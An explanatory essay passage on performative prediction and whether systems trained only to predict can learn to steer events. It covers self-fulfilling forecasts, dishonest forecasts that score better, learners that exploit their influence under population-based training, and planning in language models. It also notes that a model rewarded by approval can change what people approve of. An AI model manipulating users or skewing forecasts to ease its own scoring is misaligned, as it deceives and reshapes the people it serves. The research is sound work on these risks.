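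## Can a system trained only to predict steer events?

A forecast can influence the event it predicts if people read it and act on it. If a newspaper predicts a run on a bank, its readers may withdraw their money and cause the run. A forecasting program could therefore influence events even if its engineers trained it only to be accurate and nothing in it represents an outcome to bring about. A bacterium, by contrast, does not use up the oxygen around it by turning down its oxygen genes, and a tree does not bring on winter by preparing for it.

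### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts (*Performative Prediction*, 2020). A bank might estimate that a customer is likely to default on a loan and therefore charge her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. A prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts, as when a good collision alarm prevents the crash it warns of (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, 2020).

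Suppose a newspaper prints a program's forecast *p* of the probability that each week's concert will sell out. Readers hurry to buy tickets when they expect a full house, so the true probability is 0.2 + 0.6*p*. If the program forecasts 0.2, 32 per cent of concerts sell out. After its engineers refit it to these results, it forecasts 0.32, and 39 per cent sell out. With repeated refitting, the forecasts approach 0.5, where they stop changing because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. This is the only self-consistent forecast, meaning one that is correct once its own effect is counted.

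Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable, because refitting the program to the outcomes it produces leaves the forecast unchanged. They proved that repeated refitting reaches a stable point if the forecasts' influence is weak enough and the measure of error meets certain conditions. Otherwise the forecasts may never settle. If readers stayed away from concerts they expected to be crowded, so that a forecast of *p* made the probability of a crowd 1 − *p*, a program that started at 0.2 would alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever as it was refitted.

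A stable forecast need not have the lowest error. The squared error is (1 − *p*)² if the concert sells out and *p*² if it does not, so its expected value is

(0.2 + 0.6*p*)(1 − *p*)² + (0.8 − 0.6*p*)*p*² = 0.2 + 0.2*p* − 0.2*p*².

| Forecast | True probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

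The only correct forecast, 0.5, has the worst score. If *p* is the forecast and *q* is the true probability, the expected squared error is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term measures how uncertain the event is, and the second measures how wrong the forecast is. Moving the forecast from 0.5 to 1 makes it wrong by 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the error, but it also makes the concerts more predictable, which reduces the first term from 0.25 to 0.16. The total error therefore falls from 0.25 to 0.20.

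Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, proved that a stable point can be the worst possible choice even when refitting reliably leads to it. Whether it is depends on how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. If the probability in the concert example were 0.3 + 0.4*p*, the forecast of 0.5 would still be stable, but its error of 0.25 would be the lowest, compared with 0.30 for a forecast of 0 or 1. The stable forecast changes from the best choice to the worst when the number multiplying *p* rises above 0.5.

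Miller and colleagues conclude that a learner should estimate how its predictions change the world and then minimise the resulting error. That may be reasonable for a lender who bears the losses, but it is bad advice for the newspaper, whose readers want to know how likely the concert is to sell out.

### The same error, two kinds of training

Suppose the program now forecasts a 0.6 chance that a concert will sell out, and as a result 56 per cent of concerts do. If the engineers refit the program to these results, they lower the forecast to 0.56, treating the results as if they did not depend on the forecast.

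They could instead try different programs in similar towns and keep the one with the lowest error. A program that forecasts 0.6 has an expected error of 0.248, and one that forecasts 0.7 has an expected error of 0.242, so they keep the second. In the next round, 0.8 has a lower error than 0.7, and the forecast eventually reaches 1. If they had started below 0.5, it would have gone to 0.

Each of these programs could consist of a single number. None of them represents a full concert hall as a goal, but the selection reliably produces forecasts that push events to one extreme or the other. This is implicit goal-directedness in Trestman's sense. If the selection process counts as part of the system, the system also meets Kenton and colleagues' test for agents, because it would have settled on different forecasts if forecasts had affected concerts differently.

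The engineers used the same measure of error in both procedures, but only one procedure gives a forecast credit for its effect on the concerts. Refitting identifies the forecast that would have best matched the results already in, so a forecast gains nothing by having made those results more predictable. Choosing between programs by their scores after publication rewards forecasts that make the results more predictable. A system trained only to predict can therefore learn to steer events if its training rewards the effects of its predictions on those events.

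### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", from his sequence *Partial Agency* (2019), is about this problem. The staff of a company argue about what their powerful prediction machine will do. An intern worries that its answers will shape events. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* quotes the line "If it says stocks will rise, they'll rise". If several predictions would each make themselves true, something has to determine which one the machine gives. Another worry is that the machine will nudge people into becoming easier to predict.

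A mathematician in the story replies that training only moves the machine's answers towards what happened, and does not search for the answers with the best consequences, as reinforcement learning would. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where a trader can profit by secretly causing an unlikely event he has bet on. Demski later said he did not confidently endorse any of the characters' views.

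The concert example supports the mathematician, as long as the engineers only refit the program. But the intern's worry remains when there are several self-consistent forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example of a bank run whose probability, after a published forecast *p*, is

*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

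The self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the engineers start with a forecast of 0.5 and keep refitting, the forecast falls to 0.1 and the bank will probably survive. If they start with 0.7, it rises to 0.9 and the bank will probably suffer a run. The choice of starting forecast can therefore ruin the bank, even though the training never favoured a run.

A program that won a competition for the lowest squared error would wrongly announce that a run was certain. The announcement would make the probability 0.946, so the expected error would be 0.054, compared with 0.09 for each of the correct forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9.

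### Can a better scoring rule keep forecasts honest?

Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is made public. They asked whether any scoring method would always give honest forecasts the best expected score. They considered proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster who cannot affect events gets the best expected score by reporting its real beliefs. Squared error is one such rule. Another is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which engineers use to train language models.

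A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the honest forecast does best when forecasts have no influence on the outcome. For every such rule, there are cases in which influence makes a dishonest forecast do better. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a best-scoring forecast short of complete certainty is almost never exactly honest. Under squared error, this is because a small misstatement adds only the square of its size to the expected error, while the reduction in uncertainty from shifting the event's probability is usually proportional to its size. Suppose an event has probability 0.24 + 0.2*p* when the forecast is *p*. The honest forecast is 0.3, with an expected error of 0.210. A forecast of 0.23 makes the true probability about 0.29 and lowers the expected error to 0.207.

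When there are only two possible outcomes, a scoring rule can make the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honest, but its penalties for errors then have to vary enormously. An error might cost a human expert a few cents when the probability is near one half and millions of dollars when it is near two thirds. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee near-honesty in every situation where forecasts influence outcomes with a given strength. In about 950 simulated cases with five outcomes, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

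Changing the training works better than changing the score. If each new forecast is fitted only to the outcomes of the previous one, any forecast the process settles on is honest. Oesterheld and colleagues found that prediction markets also end up close to honest forecasts when each trader has little influence. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead puts forecasters in a zero-sum contest, where making an event more predictable brings no advantage because it helps a rival just as much. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews several newer versions of retraining, including one that slows the changes to prevent large jumps.

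An honest forecast can still be a bad one to publish. For example, a shop that expects to sell 100 loaves may order only 100 and sell them all, even though 200 people wanted one. Its forecast was right, and if the shop learns only from its sales, it will order 100 again.

### When learners exploit their own influence

Ordinary training can work against a tendency to steer. If part of a network makes a worse prediction now to get easier ones later, its error goes up now, and training tends to correct it. Krueger and colleagues tested whether this protection can fail.

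In the simplest test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. If the program predicts more than 0.5 for one number, however, the other number is not random in the next round. That prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but makes the next round easier to predict.

Programs that learned by ordinary gradient descent kept predicting values near 0. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the speed of learning. With large populations, the learners often began to predict one number less accurately to make the other easier to predict. The measure of error was the same as before, but the copying and replacing had kept the learners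 whose earlier bad predictions were now reducing their error. Garson would probably count this copying and replacing as selection.

In another test, a learner chooses each round whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in that round and raises it by 1 in the next. The designers set the learner to count only the present reward, so it should have defected every time. Simple learners did, but population-based training again led many to cooperate.

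Even without an outer process of selection, Q-learning, a common method, sometimes failed this test. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It usually repeated its last choice, so most of its cooperation followed cooperation, with a reward of 0, and most of its defection followed defection, with a reward of −0.5. Cooperation therefore looked better, although defecting would have earned a higher reward in any single round. Making a learner ignore the future is therefore not enough, because its past behaviour can affect the data it learns from.

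Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that predicts which articles people will click on. Seeing an article increased people's interest in its topic, and people who disliked what they saw used the service less. Under population-based training, the service became accurate sooner and changed its users' interests more. This shows that changing the training method alone can increase how much such a service changes its users' interests. It is not evidence about how real readers behave, because the experimenters wrote the users' reactions into the simulation.

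Moving the learners between separate copies of the environment largely solved the problem in the two simple tests, because when a learner made the next round easier, a different learner got the benefit. This method did not work well in the news simulation.

### How language models learn to predict

A language model learns mainly from text that people have already written. Engineers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that came next.

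During training, a language model predicts text that has already been written, such as an old newspaper article, so its predictions cannot make the rest of the text easier to predict. But when someone uses the model to write, each token it produces becomes part of the text it continues, so its predictions help create what it is predicting.

After training a model to predict, companies usually train it further by rewarding whole answers, which can reward the model for its answers' effects on the world. Krueger and colleagues warn that when the reward is people's approval, a model can get more of it by changing what people approve of. The rest of this discussion covers what prediction alone can produce.

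The 2022 essay *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares a model trained on prediction to the laws of physics, which determine how a scene unfolds but aren't directed toward any particular ending. Similarly, a model can continue a story in which a detective wants to catch a thief and the thief wants to escape. Both characters have goals, but on this view the model producing their words has neither goal.

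This fits the fact that the same model can continue texts by people with opposite aims, but it does not settle what happens inside the model. To continue the words of someone with a purpose, a model may need an internal state that guides its output in some of the ways the purpose guides that person's words.

### Preparing for later words

At each token, a language model computes internal states that it can reuse at later positions. These states often carry information about words several places ahead. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, consider two explanations. In "pre-caching", the model computes something because it will help with a later prediction, even though it is no use for the present one. In "breadcrumbs", whatever helps with the present prediction also happens to help later.

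Ordinary training can reward pre-caching, in which a model prepares information at one token for predicting a later one. When the model makes an error at the tenth token, training also adjusts the computation at the third token if the later prediction used it. This adjustment passes through the model's internal states, not through the world, so it cannot teach the model to choose an earlier token that makes the later one easier to predict.

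Wu and colleagues tested the explanations with "myopic" training, which blocks these corrections from later tokens. They first used a task in which a model reads a series of numbers and sometimes has to add up the sines of multiples of the last ten numbers. Calculating ten sines at once is hard, so it helps to calculate each one as its number arrives. Ordinary models learned to do this. In the version that required the sum every time, their error was 0.007. The myopic models had an error of 1.26, no better than always answering 0.

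The difference was small on ordinary English. The table gives the results for a version of GPT-2, a small language model. A lower error means better prediction.

| Training | Error per token in nats |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No use of earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The myopic model kept about 94 per cent of the benefit the ordinary model got from earlier tokens, so most of what a small model carries forward seems to be breadcrumbs. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to the largest Wu and colleagues tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

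*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) looked for pre-caching in Gemma 2, an open model from Google. Features that training had favoured because they helped predict later tokens were *less* useful for reading off words up to five places ahead than features that helped with the immediate prediction. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation for ordinary text, but ordinary text seldom requires choosing a word many places in advance. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found different results for different tasks. In models that produced strings from an artificial grammar, the internal computation mostly concerned the next few tokens, whereas in models that had to find a path, it also carried considerable information about tokens further ahead.

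### A rabbit at the end of the line

Rhyme is a good test of planning because a poet who waits until the last word to think about the rhyme may find no word that fits. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers reported how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers used a second network to break the model's activity down into features, each of which tends to be active for a recognisable idea. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line.

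The researchers then changed these features to see whether they affected the line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model often ended with "habit" and changed the words before it, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". Adding a "green" feature taken from another poem could make the line end in "green", even though it did not rhyme. In the carrot couplet, changing the features had an effect only when it was done at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70 per cent of the time.

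The "rabbit" features also made the word "like" more probable, because "like" leads naturally to a comparison with a rabbit. This shows that the expected ending influenced the words leading up to it. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed the others, or the model may not always plan.

### Do other models do this?

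In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues used a simpler method to look for planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. To change a rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they averaged the model's activity at the end of lines with each rhyme, subtracted the "-ing" average from the "-ight" average, and added the difference, slightly enlarged, at a single token near the end of the first line. In most models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. It could also change the middle of the second line. In one model, it changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

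Maar and colleagues also removed the first line and the last word of each couplet and asked each model to supply the missing word. Every model supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line must have made that rhyme more likely. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal and appears even in small models.

That conclusion is probably too strong. They often made the change at the last word of the first line, which the next line has to rhyme with. If the change makes the model treat "wing" as a word ending in "-ight", a model that does not plan will still use that word later to rhyme with "-ight". The changes in the middle of the line show that the rhyme has an effect before the end, but the model could be predicting a likely ending again at each word, without storing one at the line break.

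In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested separately whether models contain information about a coming rhyme and whether they use it. In three families of models, they could read the rhyme from the activity at the line break, more clearly in larger models. But replacing that activity showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on it.

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tried Anthropic's kind of intervention on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one case, when Gemma had only the last word of a verse left to write, adding a feature for "around" at the final position raised the probability of that word from about 5 in 100 million to 46 per cent. Adding it anywhere else did almost nothing. Jacopin first presented this as a replication of Anthropic's result, but according to a correction in July 2026, changes at the line break have no effect in these models.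 At the final position the model is about to produce the rhyme, so the experiment shows how it chooses a word but doesn't show that it planned the word in advance.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if the same representation helps cause both a later word and the earlier words that lead up to it. Some models meet this standard in easy cases, such as when a feature for "accountant" makes a model write "an" instead of "a". In couplets, models often identify a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead. Anthropic's rabbit example is good evidence that a model trained to predict can represent a word in advance and write towards it, but most of the open models tested so far seem to do this only over short distances.

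### Is the rhyme word a goal or a prediction?

In the couplet about the carrot, the "rabbit" features seem to meet the definition of a represented goal. They stand for an outcome, a line that ends in "rabbit", and guide the model's words towards it. Their content also appears to matter, because replacing them with features for "green" steers the line towards "green" instead. Soto-Astorga and Letelier may be right that fixed rules compute each of the model's states, but the model still prepares for a word before writing it.

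The same features are also a prediction of how the line will end. During training, the model could not make a poet's line end in "rabbit". It could only get better at predicting the next word, and predicting the ending helps with that because "like" is more probable earlier in a line that will end in "rabbit". When the model writes its own poem, the predicted ending influences which words it writes first, and those words make that ending more likely.

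*Prediction and Decision* (2026) distinguishes prediction from decision by the reasons that bear on each. A tennis player can predict that she will lose by considering how well her opponent plays, just as she would to predict anyone else's defeat. To decide whether to lose, she needs reasons for losing, such as a bribe. This distinction is hard to apply to a model that completes a rhyme with "rabbit". The facts that "rabbit" rhymes with "grab it" and that rabbits like carrots are good reasons for a poet to choose the word and good evidence for a reader that the poet will choose it. The model's training required it to use such facts only as evidence, but when it writes, using them as evidence has the same result as using them as reasons.

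In one way, the couplet illustrates active inference's boldest claim better than the sun-seeking lizard does. The lizard's model needed a separate set of preferences to send it to the warm rock, but Anthropic's results don't require a separate preference for "rabbit", because a prediction about the line is enough to produce the line.

An experimenter could try to separate an expectation from an aim by changing the line after the model has begun it, for example by replacing "like a starving" with "a powerful". If the model only expected "rabbit", it should switch to "habit", which now fits better. If it were aiming for "rabbit", it might add words so that the line could still end with "rabbit". But a model that accurately predicted a poet determined to use "rabbit" would do the same. The experiment could show how persistently the model keeps to the word, but not whether it is aiming for the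 word itself or predicting a poet who is.

Under the definition, the same state can be both a prediction and a represented goal, and the "rabbit" features appear to be both. Someone who accepts the simulator view can say that the goal belongs to the poet the model is imitating, not to the model. That is reasonable if it means that the model has no lasting goal of writing about rabbits. But the state that guides the line is still inside the model, even if the goal is attributed to the poet.
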